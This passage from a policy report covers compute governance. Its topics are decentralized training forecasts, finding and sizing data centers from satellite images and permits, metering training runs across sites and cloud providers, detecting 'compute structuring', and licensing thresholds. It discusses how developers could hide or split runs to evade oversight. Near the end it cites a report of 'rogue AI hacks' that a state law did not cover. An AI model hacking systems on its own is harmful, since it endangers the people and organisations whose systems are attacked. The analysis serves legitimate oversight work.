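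Large AI companies could supply the missing chips, but they have little reason to join decentralized projects. They can train more efficiently by building data centers, and they can adopt any useful method those projects produce. Epoch AI therefore expects decentralized training to remain with smaller companies, which it considers unlikely to gather frontier amounts of compute this decade.

The 2026 record suggests the forecast was, if anything, too favorable to the networks. A 20-fold increase would have taken the largest decentralized run to around 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2026, but Covenant-72B, the largest documented so far, is still within the range Epoch AI gave for 2025. Compute grew eightfold in the 15 months between the technical reports on INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, or about fivefold a year, which is no faster than at the frontier.

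Epoch AI may also have overestimated the speed of the network behind Covenant-72B. It put the effective speed at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about 300 times slower than a frontier data center. The batch sizes and round times in the later paper give about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, more than 4,000 times slower than the data center. Extra contributors can't explain the discrepancy, because the run never used more than 20 at once.

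A single donor can currently give an open project more computing power than these networks can. In September 2026, Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced an open training run on computing time donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife. The model uses 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters for each token. Training it on the planned 18 trillion tokens would take about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B. The developers expected to finish pretraining on December 1.

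If frontier compute grew fivefold again in 2026, the gap is now about 6,000-fold. To close it by the end of 2030, decentralized runs would have to grow about 45-fold a year. The first sign that Epoch AI was wrong would be a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, completed in 2027 with independent contributors, that produced a model as good as a centrally trained one. The case would be convincing only after a second jump of the same size in 2028, since one rich sponsor could pay for the first.

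The forecast could also fail if frontier models stop using more training compute. Some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, at most about 200 times as much as Covenant-72B. A network whose training compute really did grow 20-fold a year would close that gap in less than two years.

Many rules also apply well below the frontier. Scher and colleagues would require approval for training above 10²² FLOP and ban it above 10²⁴. Covenant-72B used far more than the first limit and about half of the second. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is 21 times Covenant-72B's total, and reaching it in a run of the same length would take the equivalent of about 3,600 H100s. A decentralized network would pass that threshold even at the bottom of Epoch AI's range, which is 50 times the compute of the largest runs in 2025.

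## Whether the data centers can be found

How easily a government can find the data centers behind a training run depends mostly on how much power they draw. The 3,600 H100s it would take to reach the EU's threshold draw about 5 megawatts, and a building that uses so little power looks like many others from above. The largest AI campuses draw about a gigawatt, and outsiders can watch them being built from the start.

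### How outsiders find a site

A search for data centers usually starts with written sources rather than satellite images. Epoch AI learns of many sites through company announcements, news reports, social media and other people's databases, according to its *Methodology*. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched satellite images of the county and found a large patch of cleared land. They recognized the buildings, which matched those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

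In a close-up image, three features together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory. Cooling units with fans on top sit on the roof or beside the walls. Backup generators stand in a row along the building. A substation connects the site to the grid, though in China it is often inside a building.

Documents provide much of the information that images can't. American data centers normally need an air quality permit because their diesel generators pollute, and the application often lists the owner, the number of buildings and the capacity of each generator. Some companies publish more than they have to. Crusoe, the developer of OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, disclosed information about the campus's power capacity and number of GPUs in a corporate report. Memphis's city utility published a map showing the substations for xAI's Colossus and their capacities.

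Images can also expose false or premature claims. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives two examples. Khazna, an Emirati data center company, announced on April 21, 2025, that the steel structures at its Ajman site were complete. An image from April 3 showed unfinished foundations, and the frame was only nearing completion in August. At Colossus, xAI had permission for 15 gas turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35.

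The Federation of American Scientists is more doubtful about finding a site without knowing where to look, since a large data hall can look like any other big building. The Mississippi search doesn't show whether this can be done, because Epoch AI already knew which county to search, and someone looking for a secret site might not.

Thermal images may eventually help find data centers. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to tell whether a site is running. The HotSat-2 satellite, launched in March 2026, can take them at 3.5 meters per pixel. That is probably sharp enough to show warm roofs and chillers, but the Federation leaves testing this on data centers to future research.

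### From fans to chips

A Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska, shows how Epoch AI gets from a picture to an estimate of computing capacity:

1. An analyst counts the cooling equipment. One building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. A model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products puts their combined capacity at 210.5 megawatts of heat.
2. If possible, the analyst checks that figure against a document. A permit for the building gives a flow of 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By the industry's usual conversion, 3 gallons per minute carry away 4,396 watts, so the towers can remove (144,480 ÷ 3) × 4,396 W ≈ 212 megawatts.
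3. The analyst converts cooling into IT power, the power available to the computing equipment. Cooling capacity lies between IT power and the total power of the facility, which Epoch AI assumes is 1.2 times IT power for a company like Google. The building's IT power should therefore be between 175 and 210 megawatts.
4. The analyst divides IT power by the power each chip needs. For Google's servers, Epoch AI multiplies the chip's own power by 1.74 to cover the rest of the server, the network and other equipment. It usually has to guess the type of chip from what the company acquired about three months before the building opened.

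For the whole site, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* arrives at 237 megawatts of IT power and 199,000 H100-equivalents.

The model closely matches the permit for Omaha, but it may be less accurate elsewhere. Based on product specifications, the true cooling capacity could be as low as half the estimate or as high as twice it. In practice, the model's results have fallen between 77 and 118 percent of reference values from other sources, but Epoch AI used those same values to adjust the model. Epoch AI estimates more broadly that a figure for IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80 percent of the time.

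Misidentifying equipment can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI once mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Extra sources help catch such mistakes. For Abilene, Epoch AI had six sources, with estimates ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and it settled on 147.

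Heim and Pilz argued in 2024 that satellite images reveal little about a site's power use or the number and type of its chips. Their view now looks too pessimistic about power, but they were right about chips, whose number and type analysts still have to infer from sales records.

### What the map leaves out

According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the group's public explorer covered 86 sites in September 2026, with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. By December 3 the estimate had risen to 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. The interval is wide partly because the world total is itself estimated from chip sales.

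Some of the missing capacity is in places where Epoch AI hasn't looked much. It mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024, and most of its sites are in the United States. Only three of the 86 were in China, which Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes to the limits of open sources. More of the missing capacity is in data centers below 100 megawatts, which could add up to a lot of computing power. Some large buildings are also hard to assess. For example, Amazon's standard data center can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips but has no obvious fans outside.

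Much of the missing capacity is probably not hidden. SemiAnalysis, which sells its data to companies, tracks over 5,000 data centers outside China. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) report in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that it added more than 1,000 in China in September, and that all these facilities together will have about 110 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2026. The 96 sites that Epoch AI now covers have 15.1 gigawatts of IT power. The two totals may not measure the same thing, but most of the difference must be data centers that do ordinary computing or hold AI chips that nobody has attributed to them. A government with a similar list would still have to work out which buildings hold AI chips.

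The chips Epoch AI doesn't cover could support frontier training runs. Even if it covers 79 percent of the world's 15 million or more H100-equivalents, the remaining chips, over 3 million, are enough for ten simultaneous 100-day runs of 10²⁷ FLOP each.

### A test in Inner Mongolia

Data centers are harder to find in China. Published estimates of the country's data center capacity differ by a factor of 15, according to Everlyn and colleagues. The largest tenant doesn't file annual reports with the US securities regulator, and several of the biggest landlords have never gone public.

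In November 2026, Cottier and Bye used satellite images to examine Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia (*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*). The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. The northern zone has far fewer cooling towers than the others, so they concluded that it probably doesn't house powerful AI chips. Four apparently complete buildings in the other zones had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of IT power.

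They also looked for signs that the buildings were in use. One image seems to show water vapor above a cooling tower. In another, the fans have colored ghosts. The satellite's camera records different colors at slightly different moments, so moving objects leave these ghosts. They judged from such signs that three of the four buildings were running. Epoch AI found a local government notice that the fourth had completed an acceptance filing around September 23.

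Cottier and Bye lowered their estimate for the three running buildings to 170 megawatts after news that racks in the area were only about 76 percent full. They then assumed that Huawei had filled each building with the chips it was selling four months earlier. That gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Their central estimate was about 7 percent of the computing capacity they gave for Colossus 2.

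This is good evidence that outsiders can measure a large Chinese site to within a factor of about two, but weaker evidence that they can find one, because Huawei wasn't hiding Horinger. Construction began in October 2023 after an official ceremony, and Huawei's documents describe the servers. A better indication of whether outsiders can find large sites is that Cottier and Bye searched China's major data center hubs and found only two others likely to match or exceed Horinger, though a secret site could be outside those hubs.

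Estimating a data center's chips from its power is also riskier when the owner is unknown. With chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, the same 170 megawatts could support about 200,000 H100-equivalents, two and a half times the estimate for Horinger. Nobody has suggested that Huawei filled its own campus with Nvidia chips, but an analyst looking at an anonymous building could not tell from its cooling towers whether it held smuggled ones.

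Models based on chillers and cooling towers may also give the wrong figure for how much heat leaves data centers with new cooling designs. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026) describes a campus called Galaxy, planned for up to 800 megawatts, that has no central chillers. Its heat still has to leave the buildings, and the campus is hard to miss because the surrounding industrial zone had 22 data center projects and nearly 30,000 construction workers.

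### Why companies want more than one site

The biggest reason for spreading data centers out is the wait for electricity. In 2025, Epoch AI reported that US grid operators took more than 55 months to process a connection request for 200 megawatts or more. Utilities also hesitate to build power lines for one enormous customer that might go bankrupt or need less electricity than it promised. Several smaller customers in different regions are less risky. The grid's spare power is also scattered. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the existing US grid could supply another 76 gigawatts to data centers if those centers cut their use for 22 hours a year.

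A company can avoid some of the wait by generating its own electricity, but the neighbors may object. At Colossus, xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints. Tan and colleagues report that opposition to data centers in Texas is at a record high. Whether this favors several sites over one is not clear. A company with five sites has five communities to persuade, and Epoch AI lists having to deal with different permit systems as a disadvantage of spreading out. But if one town refuses, the company can go ahead with the other four. Local opposition also makes secrecy harder, since people who object to a data center tend to publicize it.

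SemiAnalysis' *Multi-Datacenter Training* reported in 2024 that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already planning to train across several campuses, and gave permits, construction times and power as reasons.

Epoch AI's 2025 design for a 10-gigawatt training run places data centers near 23 existing gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and connects them in a ring with 4,800 kilometers of fiber. Together they would perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, about 100 times as much as xAI used for Grok 4.

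The sites would use ordinary data parallelism, the most demanding case for the network. Epoch AI imagined a model with 72 trillion parameters and links that carry 6 petabits (6 × 10¹⁵ bits) per second. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the ring, so each exchange would take

(72 × 10¹² × 16 bits) ÷ (6 × 10¹⁵ bits per second) + 0.024 seconds ≈ 0.22 seconds

Each training step would take almost five seconds. Even if the chips sat idle during every exchange, the run would finish less than five days late.

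Laying the fiber would cost about $290 million and the switches another $120 million. The data centers would cost around $90 billion and the servers $150 billion, so the network would add less than 0.2 percent to their combined cost.

The technical part of this is convincing, especially since low-communication methods would need much less bandwidth. The choice of sites is more speculative. Epoch AI used the gas plants as a stand-in for power available nearby and thought those particular plants probably couldn't supply so much. Getting permits for thousands of kilometers of cable across many states would also be complicated. Epoch AI expected companies to prefer single campuses while they could get enough power, and to link sites for clusters above 10 gigawatts.

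### The networks companies have built

Companies have built the links sooner than that. In November 2025, Microsoft connected its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are roughly 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. The Wisconsin site has only 369 megawatts of IT power so far, though Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* projects 2,263 megawatts by the second quarter of 2028.

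Microsoft's network includes 120,000 miles of fiber. Telecom companies usually count every strand in a cable separately, so the cables are probably much shorter. Counted by strand, Epoch AI's 23-site ring would need about 720,000 miles. According to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, some of the company's fiber was new and some was cable it had bought years before. An overseer who watches for new trenches would miss the older cable.

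Other companies have similar plans. Google Cloud advertises a network that can join 134,000 TPUs in one data center, or more than a million across several sites, into one training cluster. Sunkad and Baldonado (2026), in *OCP Summit 2026*, describe Meta's petabit-scale network for multi-site clusters, and regional networks for longer distances.

The technology is also reaching smaller firms. WhiteFiber, a cloud provider, has linked data centers across 83 kilometers at 136 terabits per second, according to WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026), an advertisement from one of WhiteFiber's suppliers. The link uses dark fiber, which is unused cable already in the ground.

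Most of this information comes from companies that want to sell computing time or equipment. It supports the conclusion that they can run one job across several sites, but not that they often do.

### Large, medium and small sites

A gigawatt campus is very hard to hide. Construction takes months even at a site built as fast as Galaxy, where the first 120 megawatts were ready within a year, and the cleared ground shows up on free satellite images. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* singles out the massive chillers as what makes large sites discoverable. Other signs are less dependable. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says the company chose its Atlanta site for the reliable grid power and did without on-site backup generation for the GPUs, so analysts can't look for a row of those generators in the images or a permit for them in the files. Epoch AI still found and measured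 the site.

If the same company instead built a dozen 300-megawatt sites, each would still be three times the size that Epoch AI looks for, so an overseer could find them all. But the overseer couldn't see whether the sites worked together. Epoch AI doesn't assume that buildings share a network even when they are neighbors on one campus. This hardly matters to a government that only wants to know how much capacity a company has, because it can add up the company's sites. The total will be wrong, though, if the company rents from several landlords under unpublished contracts.

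Sites of a few megawatts may be harder to find. With fast chips, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP over 40 sites needs about 5 megawatts at each, or 10 if the developer also makes up for the quality lost by splitting the run. Microsoft's racks draw about 140 kilowatts each, so 5 megawatts would power around 36 of them. Khazna's building in Ajman is supposed to have 20 halls of 5 megawatts each. A developer could put one such hall in an existing office or industrial building. The Federation of American Scientists warns that the usual signs of a data center may be missing there.

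An analyst's one clue would be an unusual amount of cooling for the building's size, because AI servers often use more than ten times as much power for their floor space as the industry average. Cottier and Bye used the same reasoning to rule out Horinger's northern zone. They were comparing a few buildings on a campus they already knew, but a search for 40 small sites would have to cover thousands of data centers and many other buildings with chillers on the roof.

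Companies have little ordinary reason to split a run this finely. Epoch AI remarks in a footnote to its 23-site design that very small data centers offer little advantage "except perhaps for concealing them". A developer who did it would look suspicious once discovered, but discovery would probably have to come from chip sales records, an inspection or an informant.

### What goes on inside

Finding a data center doesn't reveal who uses it. Epoch AI marks Google DeepMind's use of the Omaha site as speculative and OpenAI's use of Fairwater Wisconsin as likely. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* lists ByteDance only as a possible owner and user of the chips at that Chinese site, one of the two that may be larger than Horinger.

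The type of work a data center is doing is even harder to determine. Microsoft designed its Fairwater sites to switch between pretraining, later training stages and generating artificial data, and its network can move jobs from one site to another. Epoch AI notes that a data center can also run many jobs at once or divide its chips among several users. The work may change from one day to the next without any change visible in satellite images.

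The upper limit from a capacity estimate is often too high to be useful. At 40 percent utilization, Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents could reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about four days. The site's cooling towers would look much the same whether it passed that threshold dozens of times a year or never.

Electricity use might reveal more. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then pause together to exchange data, so a site's power draw can swing by hundreds of megawatts. A utility could notice that pattern. But the swings threaten the stability of the grid, and Microsoft has worked with partners to smooth them by giving the chips extra work during quiet periods, limiting their power and storing energy on site. As these measures improve, an overseer can learn less from a site's power use and needs more access to the machines or their records.

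## Metering a run that spans sites and cloud providers

The hardware method estimates training compute as number of chips × running time × peak speed × utilization. If a run uses several sites or several types of chip, the overseer calculates this for each group of chips and adds the results. An overseer with access to the records can add up chip-hours from ten sites as easily as from one.

The formula doesn't depend on where the chips are or how fast the links between them are, but each group of chips adds facts to collect. Peak speed depends on the number format as well as the type of chip. An H100, for example, performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. With 16-bit numbers and 40 percent utilization, one H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour.

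In this example, a developer pretrains a model on its own two campuses and rents chips from two cloud providers for other stages. Chips that generate text spend much of their time reading the model from memory, so the example assumes they run at only 20 percent utilization.

| Stage | Where | H100-hours | Utilization | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Own campuses | 5 million | 40% | 7.13 × 10²⁴ |
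| Reinforcement learning: updating the model | Own campus | 0.5 million | 40% | 0.71 × 10²⁴ |
| Reinforcement learning: writing attempts | Cloud provider A | 2 million | 20% | 1.43 × 10²⁴ |
| Generating training data | Cloud provider B | 2 million | 20% | 1.43 × 10²⁴ |
| All stages | | 9.5 million | | 10.7 × 10²⁴ |

Pretraining alone is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but the total is just above it. A meter that covered only the developer's own campuses would miss more than a quarter of the compute.

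Mistakes about the chips can matter even more. If the overseer knows only that utilization was between 20 and 60 percent, the pretraining figure could be anywhere from 3.6 × 10²⁴ to 10.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the chips used 8-bit numbers at the same utilization, the estimate would double from 7.15 × 10²⁴ to 14.3 × 10²⁴. The overseer can check the estimate against the developer's declared model size and training data using the 6ND formula. A model with 100 billion parameters and 12 trillion training tokens takes 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a developer who declared those numbers would be consistent with the original estimate.

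Splitting a training run among many small sites would, if anything, increase the compute that a meter records. A run split across 40 sites may need about twice as much compute as a single-site run to produce an equally good model, so its developer would reach a given compute threshold with a weaker model.

Several organizations may hold the records of a single run. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) distinguishes the compute that developers use from the compute they own, since some developers mainly rent. Metering therefore has to track who uses the chips, and the chips' owner may hold some of the information needed to do so.

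### Adding up jobs that a customer has divided

Compute structuring is when an AI developer divides or alters its computing jobs to evade a rule based on a job's size or type. Some bank customers use the same tactic, also called structuring, when they split a large sum of cash into smaller deposits because American banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000.

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that cloud providers could detect compute structuring mostly with information they already have. They consider jobs that run one after another, jobs that run in parallel and exchange updates, and training jobs that a customer presents as something else.

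Before a job starts, the customer has to tell the provider how many machines it wants, of what type and for how long, which gives an upper limit on the compute. While the job runs, the provider tracks energy use, traffic between machines, and data entering or leaving the cluster, because it needs those figures to keep its equipment working. Some providers also record how busy the processors and their memory are. They don't collect the customer's code, data or training settings, which would violate the customer's privacy.

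The method rests on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud providers can host a frontier training run.
- They can record these measurements without invading customers' privacy.
- They know who their customers are.
- They report large jobs to each other or to a central body.
- A developer wants to finish training within about 18 months.

Seferis and Fist make the last assumption because they don't expect to make unreported training impossible. They would count it as a success if every undetected run took at least three years, since the resulting models would be out of date.

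Detection then works as follows:

1. The provider compares each job's total operations, its operations per second and the bandwidth between its machines with three limits. A job above all three counts as training, and so does any job that the customer declares as training. A job above one or two of the limits counts as possible training.
2. The limit on total operations is far below the legal one, because several jobs may belong together. For a rule that applies at 10²⁶ FLOP, the paper suggests 10²⁴.
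3. For every period of time, software adds up a customer's possible training jobs that ran one after another.
4. It also adds up jobs that ran in parallel, if they exchanged more than a set amount of data.
5. If a total exceeds the legal threshold, or if the customer was computing fast enough to train a frontier model within a few years, the provider flags the customer for inspection.

In Ball's example, someone divides a 10²⁶ FLOP training run equally among four data centers. Each part is 25 times the paper's limit for a single job, so each provider would report it. But if the four data centers belong to different companies, no company can add up the whole run. A provider may see large amounts of data leaving its cluster, but it can't see what the machines at the other end are doing.

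The method therefore needs a central body, or at least providers who share their reports. Providers could protect privacy by replacing customers' names with code numbers, as long as they all use the same code for the same customer. Seferis and Fist see the main obstacle as political, because the United States, the EU and China would have to cooperate.

They conclude that detection is probably feasible and practical, but they base this on reasoning and haven't tested it on real cloud jobs. They note that the available datasets of cloud workloads don't represent frontier training.

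False alarms could also be a bigger problem than they expect. They accept unnecessary inspections because so few companies can pay for frontier training. But at 40 percent utilization, 1,000 H100s reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month. The world's AI chips could complete about 15,000 jobs of that size every month if they did nothing else. Most of those chips do other work or belong to companies that use them themselves, but a central body might still have to sort through hundreds of reports a month.

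The paper's evidence on low-communication training is also out of date. It cites experiments on models with up to a billion parameters and expresses doubt that the methods will scale, but contributors have since trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet. A large split run would still produce a lot of traffic. The 671-billion-parameter model in the earlier estimate needs about 10 Gbit/s at each of eight sites, or about 11 petabytes per site over 100 days. A provider could easily measure that traffic, but interpreting it is harder. Seferis and Fist treat any outside traffic during training as suspicious, but large companies now have ordinary reasons to connect their sites.

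They also acknowledge that better decentralized training methods could undermine the part of their approach that links parallel jobs. They recommend that governments follow this research closely, and say that checks built into the hardware might become necessary.

### Knowing who the customer is

Providers can add up a customer's jobs only if they know which accounts belong to that customer. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. Providers would also have had to report transactions that could let a foreign customer train a large AI model with potential for malicious cyber activity, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024).

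The proposal also covered foreign companies that resell American cloud services. But it let the Secretary of Commerce set the technical definition of a "large AI model" later, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* explains. The Commerce Department asked the public which warning signs should create a presumption that a customer was training such a model, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services*.

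If the rule had taken effect, the Commerce Department would have received reports from every American provider. It could have added up a run's compute across those providers, as Seferis and Fist want a central body to do, but only for foreign customers. An American developer that divided a run among American providers would not have appeared in the reports.

The department hadn't finalized the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked President Biden's October 2023 order, the basis for the rule's AI reporting duty. The identification duty comes from an order that Trump signed in January 2021 (Arnold & Porter, 2024). It is unclear whether the department still plans to finalize the identification duty.

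In November 2026, BIS (2026), the department's export control bureau, announced new restrictions meant to stop companies from getting around the limits on chip shipments by renting chips in third countries. The main requirement took effect on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Advanced chips now need a license if they are for data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent company is based, in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo.

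To comply, a data center operator will probably have to trace who owns its customers, beyond checking a name and a credit card. That would make it easier to connect accounts later. However, the rule limits access to chips, and this requirement does not oblige the operator to measure a training run or share information with other operators.

### Logs inside a company

AI companies' own records can contain the code, the data and the purpose of a job, which cloud providers don't collect. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposed that companies regularly report how they divide their compute and let outside auditors check the figures. A week later, Larsen and Dean explained how this could work:

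1. The company logs every job in a database, with the chip-hours it used, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, the log also points to the code and datasets, and to any further jobs or AI agents that the job started.
2. Staff and AI systems classify the jobs according to whether they help make models more capable.
3. The company converts the chip-hours to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and adds them up. It also estimates how much of its hardware was idle, including spare machines and new racks that weren't running yet.
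4. It publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks, with its conversion rates and an estimate of the error. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it classified as not improving capabilities.
5. An independent auditor verifies the disclosure.

In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 64 percent of its compute to make models more capable, 19 percent to serve customers and 4 percent for other research, while 7 percent is idle.

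These disclosures measure how a company divides its compute, not how much one run uses. An auditor could still use the log to meter a run by following the links between jobs and converting the chip-hours to operations. But Larsen and Dean put attempts written for reinforcement learning under "internal inference", along with evaluations and the company's own coding agents. In the example at the start of this section, that category would hold 4 million of the 9.5 million H100-hours, because it would also include generating training data, and an auditor who looked only for jobs labeled as training would miss all 4 million.

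Classifying jobs is harder than counting hours, since a company can also learn how to build a better model from a safety experiment. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count too much than too little. The simplest rule would count all of a company's work as improving capabilities. They make exceptions, partly so that companies can still use compute for safety research, and accept that the boundaries will be fuzzy. Metering a single run mostly avoids this problem because it doesn't require judging whether the work was useful.

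Larsen and Dean think their basic version would not be reliable enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to misreport. They estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent even then. Nobody has tried it yet. Larsen and Dean published the proposal quickly and say they aren't very confident in any particular detail of it.

A measurement with a 6 percent error would be accurate enough to show whether a company had cut its research compute from 64 percent of the total to 20 percent, but not to rule out a secret training run. If an auditor can't account for 6 percent of a company's million H100-equivalents, those 60,000 could perform 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days at 40 percent utilization, which is 20 times the EU's threshold. A million is a realistic fleet for a large AI company. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent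 of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, which would be at least 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic published some figures of this kind in September 2026. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track, along with how much AI research AI itself performs and how well people oversee AI agents. Anthropic included compute because it considers compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

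Safety work took about 6 percent of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development in the week of July 13 to 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research driven by AI took about 12 percent. These are shares of one week's research compute, so they don't measure Anthropic's total compute or the amount used for any one model.

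Financial reports cover longer periods. Anthropic's IPO filing lists $8.9 billion in compute spending for the first half of 2026, most of it for research and development and less than a third for serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). For 2025, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training and research and $2.7 billion on running models, a split of roughly 60 to 40.

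Dollars are a poor substitute for chip-hours, because prices vary with the chip and the contract. But Larsen and Dean want compute disclosures to appear eventually in financial reports, where a false statement can have legal consequences. An auditor could also compare a company's cloud bills with its logs. If the company had paid for far more chip-hours than the logs recorded, the auditor would know that some jobs were missing.

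Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators from several organizations monitor its measurements, but the public may not see much of what they find. Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, a high level of access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and state which depended on redacted material.

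That assessment was about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, but a compute audit would face the same conflict. A complete log of a company's training jobs would be very useful to its competitors, so outsiders would probably have to accept the auditor's word for the total.

### When the number of sites matters

Lifland points out that an auditor has to verify both that the compute it can see follows the declared allocation and that the company has no other compute. The number of sites makes little difference to the first check. A company can't run a job across five campuses unless its software tracks which machines are taking part, so the run produces the records an auditor needs, like the logs in Google's Decoupled DiLoCo. If the company rents some of the sites, the auditor can compare these logs with the rental invoices.

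Even a training run on hundreds of strangers' computers can be easy to meter if the project is open. Machines joined and left Pluralis's run hundreds of times, so adding up their chip-hours would be tedious. But Pluralis published the number of parameters and tokens, which is enough to estimate the run's compute with the 6ND formula. Checking those numbers against the hardware would be harder than at a company with one data center.

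An uncooperative developer that owns its chips gives the overseer no records to meter, whether the chips are at one site or fifty. If the overseer finds the sites and seizes the logs, it can use the same arithmetic as before.

The layout of a run directly affects metering mainly when the developer rents computing power, because cloud providers have records even if the customer won't share any. The effect depends on how many providers the run uses. If a run spans six regions of one company's cloud, that company's accounts cover all of it. If it is split between two neighboring buildings with different owners, each owner's accounts cover only part of it, and nobody has the total until the owners pool their reports.

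Pooled cloud records would matter even if every leading developer opened its compute records to auditors, because others probably still held most of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks the leading developers' share may become much larger within a few years, in which case audits of a few companies could cover more of the world's chips.

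## What licensing rules count: operations, clusters or capabilities

Most of the rules now in force count the operations used in a training run wherever the chips are, so spreading out a run doesn't change its developer's obligations. Other rules, which have been revoked or only proposed, count the chips that an owner has connected, and a developer can avoid these rules by arranging the same chips differently. Hardly any of the rules of either kind are licenses in the strict sense, since developers in the EU and the United States don't normally need permission to start training.

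| Rule | What triggers it | Does layout matter? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP for one model | No |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP for one model | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, current form | More than 10²⁶ FLOP for one model | No |
| US order 14110 (revoked): models | More than 10²⁶ operations for one model | No |
| US order 14110 (revoked): clusters | 10²⁰ operations per second in one data center, with links above 100 Gbit/s | Yes |
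| US reporting rule proposed in 2024: clusters | 10²⁰ operations per second, with links above 300 Gbit/s | Yes |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues: runs | Approval above 10²² FLOP, ban above 10²⁴ | No |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues: clusters | More than 16 H100-equivalents together | Yes |

### Rules that count operations

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". According to Heim and Koessler's summary, its provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attackers. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

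California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, counts the compute used in the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP must publish a report when they release a model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have enacted laws on the same subjects. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) reports that California released its next steps on mandatory safety standards in November, so the duties may grow.

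A company that trains one model on five campuses has the same legal duties as if it had used one, but the duties can differ when the chips belong to different owners. California's SB 53 applies to whoever trains a model or initiates the training, which would probably include the organizer of a run with independent contributors. However, its heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The startups that organize such runs had raised only about $145 million in total by 2025, so those duties probably wouldn't apply to them, even for a run that reached 10²⁶ FLOP.

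A threshold also determines only which developers a law covers, and the law may still leave out important events. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, considers that gap a mistake.

### Rules that count connected chips

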